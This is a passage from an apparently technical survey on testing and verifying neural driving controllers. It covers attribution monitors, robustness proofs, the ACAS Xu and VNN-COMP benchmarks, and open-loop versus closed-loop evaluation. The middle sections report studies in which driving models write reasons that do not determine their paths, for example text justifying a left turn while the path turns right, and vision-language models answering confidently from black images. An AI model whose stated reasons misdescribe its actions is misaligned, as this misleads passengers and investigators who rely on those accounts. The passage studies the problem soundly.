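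ThirdEye scores each map by its average brightness, its average change since the previous map, or the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, which is a network that compresses a map and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained only on maps from normal driving, so it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. Engineers also set the alarm threshold using only normal driving, by choosing how many false alarms they will tolerate. They don't need examples of failures, whereas Yang and colleagues had to fit their risk score to known errors and collisions.

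In more than 70 simulated drives with over 350 failures, ThirdEye predicted up to 98% of the failures, up to three seconds in advance. That was 30% more than SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that applies an autoencoder to the camera images. The difference was largest for failures that Stocco and colleagues had caused by building defects into the steering network. This is probably because a defective network can fail on an ordinary road, where the camera images contain nothing unusual for SelfOracle to detect.

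The 98% isn't comparable with the 40% from Yang and colleagues, because ThirdEye was tested on failures provoked by bad weather, poor light or deliberate defects, which can differ sharply from normal driving. The three planners' failures were ordinary errors in recorded traffic.

Other monitors measure the network's uncertainty, for example by running several separately trained copies and raising an alarm when their commands diverge. These monitors need extra runs of the network but no attribution. The comparison with SelfOracle doesn't show whether attribution maps give better warnings than disagreement between copies does.

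The two attribution alarms rest on nearly opposite expectations. Stocco and colleagues expected highlighting to be focused on the road in normal driving and scattered before a failure. Yang and colleagues expected narrow focus to be the danger sign. Both may be right about their own networks, since lane keeping depends on little besides the road, while planning in city traffic depends on much more. Yang and colleagues also aligned the signs of their published figures so that higher always means riskier, which hides the direction of each effect. Their closing discussion lists "spatially diffuse" reliance among the warning patterns, the reverse of what they had expected. An engineer therefore can't tell from the shape of a map alone whether it is a warning, and has to calibrate the alarm for each network.

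### How driving models write reasons

A vision-language-action model can give an explanation in words. A language model writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on how likely it is given the input and the text so far. In a driving model, the input includes camera images and the car's recent motion. NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, which has 10 billion weights, produces a short reason with each planned path, such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead in the same lane." NVIDIA calls this a chain of causation. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts as an action, a target and a reason, and classes the text as evidence of association, not of cause.

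A driving model's training affects what an engineer can learn from the reasons it gives. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models on about 50,000 moments from real drives. To get reasons for the training examples, they gave GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model, a description of each scene and the path the human driver then took, and asked it to explain that path. The driving models therefore learned from justifications written after the fact, which may have nothing to do with what the driver was thinking.

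Another design selects the reason after the decision. In *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) feed the network's scores for four actions, such as "stop" or "turn left", into the part that selects the reasons. This helps the reason fit the action, but the reason can't have caused the action because the network had already chosen it.

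An explanation can warn of a bad decision without influencing it. Suppose a screen connected to the braking controller displays "Braking because the car ahead is braking" whenever the brake-light input is on. In the standard scene, the caption is correct. If fog hides the brake light, the braking command falls from 6 to 2 m/s² and the caption disappears. Its disappearance while the car ahead is braking would be a useful warning, because the fog affects both the caption and the braking. But the caption does not affect the brakes, so the car would brake just as hard with the screen off.

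This kind of consistency between reason and action is enough for an alarm. But the reason must have caused the action if an investigator is to learn from it why the car braked, or if an engineer is to improve the driving by correcting the reasons.

### Do reasons and paths change together?

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested consistency in Alpamayo R1 in *Lost in Fog* (2026). Both work at NVIDIA, which develops the model. They degraded the images from 1,996 recorded driving clips in eight ways, by adding noise at four levels, adding fog at two, and making the images too dark or too bright. They compared the model's outputs for the degraded and clean images, and counted a reason as changed if even one word was different.

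Across the 15,968 comparisons, the path moved by an average of 4.1 m in the 10,525 where the reason stayed the same and 21.8 m in the 5,443 where it changed. In one example, the model first described its action as keeping its distance from the car ahead. With heavy noise in the images, it wrote that nothing on the road needed attention.

These distances are less alarming than they sound. According to the published formula, each is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at all 64 points of the path. A total of 21.8 m therefore corresponds to a typical difference of about 2.7 m (21.8/√64) at each point. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call a path unsafe if this total exceeds 5 m, or about 0.6 m per point. A difference of that size could matter beside a cyclist but would often be harmless on an empty road.

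They then treated a changed reason as an alarm for such a shift. The table shows five of the eight conditions. Recall is the share of large shifts that the alarm detected.

| Image change | Reasons changed | Paths shifted by over 5 m | Recall | False alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 18.1% | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% | 0.873 |
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 0.864 |
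| Darkness | 39.0% | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% | 0.754 |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% | 0.749 |
| Severe noise | 52.7% | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 0.681 |

The alarm works best when the images are only slightly degraded and becomes less reliable as they get worse. Under severe noise, about 1,410 paths shifted by more than 5 m, but the reason in the model's output stayed exactly the same in roughly 520 of these cases. The output also described the lane as clear in equally confident wording whether the images were good or bad.

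Across the eight conditions, the share of changed reasons correlated at 0.99 with the average shift in the path. Some correlation is expected, because stronger degradation would probably change both. For individual comparisons, the correlation was 0.53. Within each condition it was between 0.38 and 0.64, so the severity of the degradation can't explain all of it.

Chance may explain some of the rest. Alpamayo R1 generates its text partly at random, so Priyadershi and Frtunikj started every run from the same random seed to rule out chance differences. But a tiny change in the image can still change one word and make the text longer or shorter. If the model also uses random numbers to produce the path, a change in text length would give it different numbers, and the path could shift for that reason alone. Rerunning the clean images with different seeds would show how large this effect is.

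A shift in the planned path isn't necessarily a mistake either. Darkness moved more than half of the paths by over 5 m, but their average error, measured against what the human driver did, rose by only 0.05 m, which could be due to chance. Even severe noise raised the average error from 2.0 to just 2.3 m. In many cases, the new path must have been about as good as the old one.

The alarm's main limitation is that it needs a clean copy of the same image, which a car in fog doesn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the reasons from one moment to the next, or training a small network to predict large shifts from the text, but they haven't tested either. Each run also took 8 to 15 seconds on a data-centre processor, longer than the 6.4 seconds the path covers.

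### Does the path depend on the reason?

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also ran Alpamayo R1 without its reasons by limiting its text to one token (a word or part of a word). The path error was 11.8% lower on average with reasons, and lower in every condition. The benefit was largest for lane changes, at 0.91 m. This is the best evidence in the study that the text contributes to the path, but it doesn't show that the content of the reason matters. Cutting the text short puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, and writing any text gives it more computation. The researchers acknowledge that a fairer comparison would let the model write meaningless text of the same length, and they describe the link between reasons and paths as a correlation.

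Song and colleagues' main model writes its reasoning, ends it with a decision, and then produces the path. They changed the reasoning directly by replacing the decision with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model continue. They also replaced the images with ones from a contradictory scene, and trained other versions of the model without some of the inputs. The table gives driving scores over three seconds, where higher is better.

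| Model | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Decision replaced | 92.39 | 92.17 |
| Images replaced | 92.36 | 92.27 |
| Trained without images or reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Trained without speed, past motion or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The scores hardly changed, although a model that followed the wrong decision should have driven noticeably worse. The version that had never received an image did as well as the complete model. The input that mattered was the text description of the car's speed, past motion and route. Continuing the current motion is usually good enough over three seconds. In the causal confusion experiments, networks with access to their past positions drove badly because they used the same shortcut.

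In another test, Song and colleagues kept the images unchanged but mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion. In every output they inspected, the model's stated reason matched the images, while the planned path followed the mirrored motion. For example, the text would justify a left turn while the path turned right. The text would have misinformed a passenger about what the car was about to do.

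There are good reasons not to generalize this result to all written reasons. The replacement changed only the final decision, so the model could still use the rest of the reasoning. A planner should also normally rely on its measured motion, and mirroring that motion creates a situation that couldn't occur with working sensors. Song and colleagues trained their own models, mostly with 7 billion weights, on a dataset where past motion predicts the next three seconds very well. Alpamayo R1 was trained differently and plans further ahead, so reasoning could have more effect on its plans.

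Still, the replacement test is a more direct test of cause than switching the reasons off, and it gave clear evidence that the reasons did not determine the path. Until a model passes such a test, its reasons are better treated as a possible warning than as an explanation of why it acted. The test is easy to repeat on any model that writes its reason before its path, by changing "stop" to "go" in the text and checking whether the path changes.

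### Do the answers depend on the image?

A model can also write a fluent, plausible reason without drawing on the camera images. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked twelve vision-language models, ten general-purpose and two built for driving, questions about traffic scenes. They asked the same questions with clean images, 15 kinds of degraded image and completely black images.

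GPT-4o correctly answered 59.0% of multiple-choice questions about how objects were moving when given clean images, and 59.5% when given black ones. Guessing among the three options would give about 33%, and people scored 93.3% with clean images. The questions named the camera and the object's position in the picture. Xie and colleagues think that such hints, together with general knowledge about traffic, let the models guess well.

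Other models did depend on the images. The largest version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, and Phi-3 fell from 54.5% to 17.5%. A model that can't see should do badly, so an unchanged score is more worrying than these drops, even though the drops look like poor robustness in a benchmark table. All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was steering a car in this study, so the percentages are weak evidence about current driving models.

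Some models could detect that an image was unusable, but they seldom mentioned it unprompted. When the question referred to the fault, such as a crashed camera, accuracy usually fell, and some models replied that they couldn't tell from the image. Developers could try to train a driving model to report unusable images unprompted. In the meantime, engineers can run the model again with black images and disregard any stated reason that does not change.

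## What does a local robustness check or proof establish?

Blacking out an image or switching off a brake light shows how a controller responds to that one change. A proof can cover every input within a range, including those nobody has tried.

A controller f is locally robust at an input x if

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every input x′ within a distance ε of x

The engineer chooses the distance ε, the tolerance δ and the way of measuring distance. For camera images, the usual measure is the largest change to any one pixel. Brightness has 256 levels, so ε = 1/255 lets every pixel become up to one level lighter or darker at once. If the controller picks one of several actions, as ACAS Xu does, it must pick the same action for every x′.

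A nearby input that changes the decision is an adversarial example. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashcam image in which turning a single pixel green changed a network's classification of a traffic light from red to green, though they concede that the example is arguably artificial. They also define the maximal safe radius, the largest ε for which every input within ε of x gets the same decision as x. If a search finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.03, the radius is below 0.03, and a proof for 0.01 shows that it is at least 0.01.

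### Searching for a counterexample

The standard search is projected gradient descent. It starts at a random point within the allowed distance and uses the gradient to change all the inputs slightly, in the direction that does most to break the requirement. If an input leaves its allowed range, the search moves it back to the edge. The search repeats this for many steps and from many starting points.

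DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, looks for errors without needing the correct answer for each image. It runs several networks trained for the same task and alters an image, for example by darkening it or covering part of it, until one network's output differs from the others. It also favours changes that activate units left inactive by earlier tests. However, if all the networks have learned the same shortcut, their outputs will match and the search will miss the problem.

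*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on an annual contest in which software tools try to prove or refute statements about neural networks. The main track had 3,373 statements. An entry called SuperSimple searches for counterexamples with projected gradient descent, then attempts a basic proof. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the 1,182 found by the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. But it completed only 544 proofs, while the winner completed 1,982.

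Simple searches therefore find most of the counterexamples in these benchmarks, but they can miss the harder ones. One set of 60 statements includes counterexamples that its designers made hard for gradient searches to find. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

### Interval bounds for the braking controller

The braking controller is small enough that its local robustness can be proved by hand. In the standard scene, the closing speed c is 10 m/s and the gap g is 20 m. If the sensors measure the closing speed to within 0.5 m/s and the gap to within 1 m, then 0.2c lies between 1.9 and 2.1, and 0.1(20 − g) lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The command therefore lies between 5.8 and 6.2 m/s² with the brake light on, and between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s² with it off. In both cases the command moves by at most 0.2 m/s² from its original value, so the controller is locally robust with that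 tolerance.

The check passes with the light off even though the braking command is too weak. Throughout the range, the command is at least 0.3 m/s² below the steady deceleration needed to avoid hitting a car ahead that holds its speed. Local robustness only requires the controller to give similar commands in similar scenes, so a controller that never brakes would pass even with a tolerance of zero.

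The result also depends on which inputs the engineer allows to vary. If the brake light may be on or off, the command ranges from 1.8 to 6.2 m/s² and the check fails. This failure doesn't indicate a defect, because the car is supposed to respond to brake lights. A controller that chooses between actions has to switch between them at some point, so a robustness check will fail for inputs close to that point, however good the controller is.

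### Linear relaxation and splitting into cases

Interval bounds are exact for this controller, but in larger networks they are often too wide. Suppose an engineer wants to cap the braking command at 8 m/s². Write s for the weighted sum 4b + 0.2c + 0.1(20 − g). A network with two units can apply the cap by computing

max(0, s) − max(0, s − 8)

When s is greater than 8, the second unit subtracts the excess. The engineer wants a proof that the cap holds whenever the brake light is on, the closing speed is between 0 and 30 m/s, and the gap is between 0 and 100 m. In these scenes, s ranges from −4 to 12.

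Interval bounds put the first unit between 0 and 12 and the second between 0 and 4. These bounds allow a difference as large as 12 − 0 = 12, so they can't prove the cap. That difference combines the first unit's highest value with the second unit's lowest, although no scene produces both.

Linear relaxation avoids much of this error by recording how each unit depends on its weighted sum. If a weighted sum h lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

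αh ≤ max(0, h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The upper line shows that the first unit is at most 0.75s + 3. With α = 0.75, the lower line shows that the second is at least 0.75s − 6. Subtracting one from the other cancels s and leaves an upper limit of 9, which is closer but still not a proof.

Splitting into cases completes the proof. If s is negative, both units output zero, so the command is zero. If s is zero or more, the first unit outputs s and the second outputs at least s − 8, so the command is at most 8.

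Verification tools do the same for whole networks by passing the bounds from layer to layer, a method called bound propagation. A unit needs splitting only if its weighted sum is positive for some inputs in the range and negative for others. In the standard scene with the light on, s stays between 5.8 and 6.2, so no splitting is needed. Small ranges usually leave fewer units to split, which is one reason proofs are much easier for small ranges than for large ones.

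Intervals and linear relaxation are sound, so anything they prove is true. They are not complete, because they can fail to prove a true statement, as the limits of 12 and 9 show. Splitting makes the method complete, but n units can require up to 2ⁿ cases.

### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that such proofs were possible for a controller of practical interest. They examined the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 units each. Earlier tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

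Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It searches for an input that violates the required property. At first, it allows some units to break the rule that negative sums become zero. It then repairs these units one at a time, and splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. Often, only about a tenth of the units had to be split. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property.

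The table shows seven of the ten properties. Lower scores are better in these networks, so the advisory with the lowest score wins.

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| Similar to the above | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 |
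| Other aircraft directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for 1 network |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample for 1 network |

These properties are more informative than local robustness because they specify the right advice. They also cover whole regions of the input space instead of the surroundings of one recorded point. Each proof still applies only within its region. For example, one of the two properties for an aircraft directly ahead concerns a head-on approach at 1,500 to 1,800 feet, so its proof doesn't cover the same encounter at 1,400 feet.

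The 35 counterexamples reflected a problem with the requirement more than with the networks. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn after the other aircraft is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable. The counterexample in the last row was a real discrepancy, because the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had shown the same problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network. In both cases a person had to decide whether the network or the requirement was at fault.

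In 2017, proving the first property in the table took about 110 hours of computing in total. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network within a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. The 186 combinations include the property on which Reluplex had run out of time.

### How large a network can be

Progress on larger networks is uneven. The table gives the 2026 results of α,β-CROWN on five sets of statements.

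| Networks | Weights | Statements | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of weights alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every statement about VGG16, by far the largest network here, but there were only 18, and some allowed just one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of the statements about them remained undecided. Transformers multiply and normalise values in ways that are harder to enclose between straight lines. The transformer benchmark also leaves out the easiest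 statements, although its networks had already been simplified.

The traffic sign results are the most discouraging for driving. No tool proved any of the statements, which allowed every pixel to change by 1 to 15 brightness levels. These classifiers use mostly two-valued weights to save memory and energy.

VGG16 was also the largest network in the previous year's contest, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Alpamayo R1, with 10 billion weights, is more than 70 times as large. These results don't suggest that a complete proof about a planner that large is feasible.

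Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but the network then tends to make more mistakes. For the 2026 contest, Kaulen supplied networks trained in this way to classify small photographs. One of them, trained for ε = 2/255, labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and software could prove that its answers were both correct and robust for 66.0% of the images. For a network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

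### Errors in the proofs themselves

Verification tools can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track, and one from α,β-CROWN. Mistakes are hardest to notice where the benchmark contains no known counterexamples. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 statements about the vision transformers, far more than any other tool. ACT's result needs independent confirmation because the benchmark's designers had removed statements with easily found counterexamples, so the benchmark may not expose a false proof.

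Rounding causes a different problem, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run the network and often when they check it. In a benchmark on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported proving 34 of 50 statements and refuting the other 16. Two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one statement has both a reported proof and a reported counterexample. The organisers didn't penalise anyone, probably because their rules accept a counterexample even if its output still meets the requirement by up to 0.0001. An engineer can avoid most such disputes by proving a slightly stricter limit than the vehicle needs. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that separate software can check.

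### Explanations with a guarantee

The same techniques can prove that a set of input features is sufficient for a decision, whatever values the other features take within a stated range. Researchers call such a set an abductive explanation. Kwiatkowska and Zhang contrast these explanations with attribution scores, which are estimates without that guarantee.

Suppose we want to explain why the braking controller commands at least 3 m/s² in the standard scene. The brake light can be on or off, the closing speed can range from 0 to 20 m/s, and the gap can be up to 60 m. The table shows the weakest command possible when some inputs are fixed at their true values and the others vary within these ranges.

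| Inputs kept at their true values | Weakest possible command |
|---|---|
| Brake light | 0 m/s² |
| Brake light and closing speed | 2 m/s² |
| Closing speed and gap | 2 m/s² |
| Brake light and gap | 4 m/s² |

In the abductive explanation, the brake light and the gap together guarantee that the car brakes, and no smaller set of inputs does. With the 20 m baseline, attribution instead gave the closing speed a score of 2 and the gap a score of 0. The results differ because attribution divides the difference in output between two scenes among the inputs, while the abductive explanation identifies inputs that keep the car braking as long as they stay the same. The gap is one of them because the car would stop braking if the gap were much longer.

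The stated range matters here as much as the baseline does for attribution. If the gap can't exceed 30 m, the brake light alone guarantees 3 m/s², so the explanation no longer includes the gap. If every input can change only slightly and the controller is locally robust, no feature has to be held fixed and the explanation is empty.

Software can find such a set by freeing one feature at a time and keeping it free if the proof still succeeds. This takes one proof attempt per feature, or 13,200 attempts for the image that the 2016 steering network receives. The result can depend on the order in which the software tries the features. If either lane marking alone is enough to determine the steering, the set will contain whichever one the software tries to free last. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a method that finds the best set by a chosen criterion, such as having the fewest features, but this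 makes the search even harder. Abductive explanations therefore suit small controllers with a few meaningful inputs much better than camera-based planners.

### Fog, glare and the gaps between test points

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how road conditions change a camera image. If light fog replaces 20% of the light from every point with grey at brightness level 200, a black pixel rises from 0 to 40. That is five times the largest change in Kaulen's benchmark (8/255), so the proof doesn't cover the foggy image, even though a driver would still see the road clearly. Glare can cause even larger changes by turning part of an image completely white.

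A larger ε doesn't solve this. At ε = 40/255, the road surface may become 40 levels brighter while the lane markings become 40 levels darker. Markings that were 80 levels brighter than the road would disappear, and a good controller should respond to that. This ε is therefore too large for lane markings, even though it is still too small to cover heavier fog.

Proofs at individual points also leave gaps between them. If each proof covers a box as wide as a tenth of each input's range, filling the input space of a five-input network such as ACAS Xu takes 10⁵, or 100,000, boxes, which a computer could manage. An image of 13,200 pixels would need 10¹³²⁰⁰ boxes. Most of those boxes contain meaningless noise, but nobody can list the ones that contain real roads. A thousand proofs around recorded images don't cover the next drive, because its images will almost certainly differ from all of them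 by more than a few brightness levels.

### Semantic perturbations and proofs over whole regions

Researchers address the problem of pixel distance with semantic perturbations, which vary something meaningful, such as camera position or fog density. For the simple fog above, a pixel of brightness p becomes (1 − t)p + 200t, where t is the density. An engineer can put this formula in front of the network as an extra layer. The proof then has to cover one number, t, instead of thousands of independent pixels. It would hold for every density from zero to the chosen limit, if fog really looked like this. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a better formula also needs the distance to every point in the image.

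The MetaRoom benchmark does something similar for camera movement in indoor scenes. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 statements and refuted 6. But the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. A car at 30 m/s travels 0.01 mm in a third of a microsecond, so these proofs have little bearing on a moving vehicle, though they are evidence that the technique works.

When no formula describes how the images change, a generative network can draw them. One benchmark joins such a network to another that estimates the distance to the car ahead. The combined network takes as inputs the true distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The tool α,β-CROWN checked 21 statements that the estimate stays close to the true distance throughout a small range of these inputs. It proved 8 and refuted 12. In a similar benchmark for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway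 by camera, it proved 59 of 60 statements that the steering output stays close to a simpler linear formula.

This improves on varying pixels independently, because each proof covers a range of recognisable scenes. But as with generated counterfactual scenes, the proof covers only images the generative network can produce, so engineers still have to compare those images with real ones.

When the inputs are a few physical quantities, a proof can cover a whole region of them, including the points between tests. Examples are the ACAS Xu properties and the proof that the braking cap holds for every gap up to 100 m. Such a proof can also require the braking command to be strong enough, which would expose the weak braking with the light off. This approach is hard to apply to camera images because nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian.

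Some region proofs cover more than single decisions because they include a model of how the system moves. In the 2026 contest, the cersyve benchmark involved proving or refuting statements about every state of small control tasks with two to six inputs. α,β-CROWN proved six and refuted six. The networks had at most about 4,000 weights.

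## Do acceptable single decisions add up to a safe journey?

In the standard scene, when the brake light of the car ahead has failed, the braking controller commands a deceleration of 2 m/s², a little less than the steady 2.5 m/s² needed to avoid a collision. A reviewer could easily accept that one command, because the car is braking, the shortfall is small, and the controller will soon compute a new command from new measurements. But whether the car hits the one ahead depends on the combined effect of all the commands.

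### From a weak command to a collision

Assume that the car ahead holds its speed and that the brakes deliver exactly what the controller commands. Let e be the part of the gap that the car has already closed, so the remaining gap is 20 − e and the closing speed is e′. With the brake light off, the command is 0.2e′ + 0.1e. The closing speed falls at this rate, which gives

e″ + 0.2e′ + 0.1e = 0

At the start, e = 0 and e′ = 10, and the solution is

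e(t) = 33.3 exp(−0.1t) sin(0.3t)

The last column of the table shows the steady braking that would still avoid a collision from that moment on.

| Time | Gap | Closing speed | Command | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20.0 m | 10.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1 s | 11.1 m | 7.8 m/s | 2.4 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2 s | 4.6 m | 5.2 m/s | 2.6 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| 3 s | 0.7 m | 2.7 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | 5.4 m/s² |

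The cars touch after about 3.3 seconds, at about 2 m/s. After two seconds the controller brakes harder than the 2.5 m/s² that would have been enough at the start, but by then the car needs 3.0 m/s² to avoid a collision. With the brake light on, the controller commands at least 4 m/s² of braking for as long as the gap is shrinking. The gap therefore shrinks by at most 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m, which leaves at least 7.5 m between the cars.

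The controller passes the earlier local robustness check in every row of the table, so that check would never catch the failure.

The controller would also do well in an open-loop test, where it receives recorded inputs and its commands don't affect the car. Suppose a human driver in the same situation brakes at a steady 2.5 m/s² and just avoids touching the car ahead after four seconds. Given a recording of this drive, the controller commands braking of 2 + 0.5t − 0.125t² m/s² after t seconds, which is on average only 0.17 m/s² weaker than the driver's. But every input in the recording depends on the driver's firmer braking, so the test doesn't test the controller in the situation its own weaker braking would have produced.

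### Compounding error

Controllers that learn by copying a human are exposed to this problem throughout training. The recordings they learn from show the states a competent driver gets into. Guan and colleagues explain that once the controller strays from these states, it may enter ones that are rare in the training data, where it makes more mistakes and strays further. Researchers call this compounding error.

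Suppose a controller issues ten commands a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong while the car is on the human driver's path. In a minute of recorded driving, an open-loop test would find 0.6 wrong commands on average. In the worst case in closed loop, the first mistake takes the car into unfamiliar states and every later command is also wrong, which gives an average of about 150 wrong commands out of 600. In general, as long as εT is small, an error rate of ε over T steps gives εT mistakes in open loop and about εT²/2 in this worst case. Doubling the length of the drive therefore doubles the open-loop mistakes and quadruples the worst-case ones.

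Real controllers usually do better because they can recover. If a controller returns to course within k steps of each mistake, it makes at most about kεT mistakes, which again grows in proportion to the length of the drive. Developers therefore try to teach controllers to recover. Guan and colleagues cite ChauffeurNet, whose developers added artificially disturbed drives to the training data. In another method, data aggregation, developers let the controller drive, ask an expert for the right action in the states it reaches, and add the answers to the training set. Both methods help only with the kinds of deviation that the added data cover.

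The pattern of steering errors matters as much as their size. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, point out that random errors may produce only a slight weave, while a lasting bias to one side leads to a crash. For example, if a car with 2.7 m between its axles is driving straight ahead and its front wheels are turned 1° too far to the left, it will be 1.5 m off its line after about 22 m unless something corrects the error. If the error instead alternates between 1° left and 1° right, the deviations mostly cancel out, although the average size of the error is the same.

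### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, so developers would like to use them to choose between controllers. Codevilla and colleagues tested whether this works by training 45 steering networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They varied the training data, network design and training method, and saved copies of each network at several stages of training. Each copy then attempted 25 trips through traffic in a town and weather it hadn't been trained on. The table shows the absolute correlation between several open-loop measures and the share of trips completed, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is no linear relation.

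| Open-loop measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Squared steering error, front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error, with disturbances added to the driving | 0.54 |
| Squared error, images from three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error, front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice among left, straight and right, front camera | 0.65 |
| Error large relative to the correct steering angle, front camera | 0.64 |

The usual measure, squared error on images from a front camera, was the worst predictor. Two of the networks had the same squared error in the unfamiliar town, 0.0066, yet one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. Squared error predicted better when the test images included views from side cameras, which face 30 degrees to the left and right. These views resemble what the front camera would see if the car were pointing off course, so the test includes some of the states from which a controller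 has to recover.

Codevilla and colleagues left out the half of the networks with the worst open-loop scores, which probably lowered the correlations. Leaving them out is reasonable because a developer usually chooses among fairly good candidates. A more serious limitation is that the networks only steered. A rule-based program with full knowledge of the simulated town controlled the speed, so weak braking like that of the braking controller could not occur.

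In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the comparison under harder conditions. They tested 82 variants of TransFuser, a planner that combines camera and lidar data, on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. They measured the driving score, the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each collision or traffic offence. The two best front-camera measures from 2018 had correlations with this score of only 0.22 and 0.56.

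Their own measure gives more weight to errors in situations where the network is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by running the network several times on each input, with some units randomly switched off, and checking how much the outputs vary. This weighting raised the correlation with driving score to 0.69, or to 0.80 when they used several separately trained networks to measure uncertainty. A correlation of 0.69 still accounts for only about half of the variation in driving score. The measure's weights were also tuned, and may suit other planners less well. On long outdoor routes with a remote-controlled car, the plain error in steering and throttle predicted the driving score better than their measure did.

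### Passing one test and failing the other

Correlations describe a group of controllers, but an engineer often has only one and wants to know whether to trust its good open-loop result in a given situation. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) tested two publicly available steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, in 50 randomly generated scenarios. A network passed the open-loop test if its average steering error was below 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the simulated car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

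| Network | Passed both | Passed open loop only | Passed closed loop only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 4 | 22 | 0 | 24 |
| Chauffeur | 9 | 17 | 0 | 24 |

Autumn passed 26 scenarios in open loop but failed 22 of them when it drove the car. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1° in every image, but the errors added up and the car ended more than 1.5 m from the lane centre.

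Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that open-loop tests are too optimistic, and that a large open-loop error always led to a serious failure in closed loop. The evidence for the second conclusion is thinner. Autumn passed only four closed-loop tests, and if the two kinds of test were unrelated, there would still be about a 6% chance that all four were among its open-loop passes. For Chauffeur, which passed nine, the chance is about 0.1%. But Codevilla and colleagues found that a network with a relatively high error may drive well, so the second conclusion doesn't hold in general.

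The scenarios were hard for these networks, which had learned from real footage but were tested on simulated drives that included snow and fog. Chauffeur also tended to make larger errors on simulated images than on comparable real ones, so its failure rate on a real road might be lower. Simulated images don't explain why the two tests disagreed, because both tests used them.

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) looked for combinations of road, weather and traffic in which open-loop tests and simulation agree, so that the time-consuming simulation could be skipped there. The study added a third network and used more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. The researchers found no combination where the probability of agreement exceeded 71%, which is too low to justify skipping the simulation.

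### From recorded paths to NAVSIM

The traditional open-loop measure for end-to-end planners is path error, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which a simple network that received only the car's speed and acceleration matched the best planners on this measure on nuScenes. Most nuScenes driving is uneventful, so a planner can score well by continuing the car's current motion.

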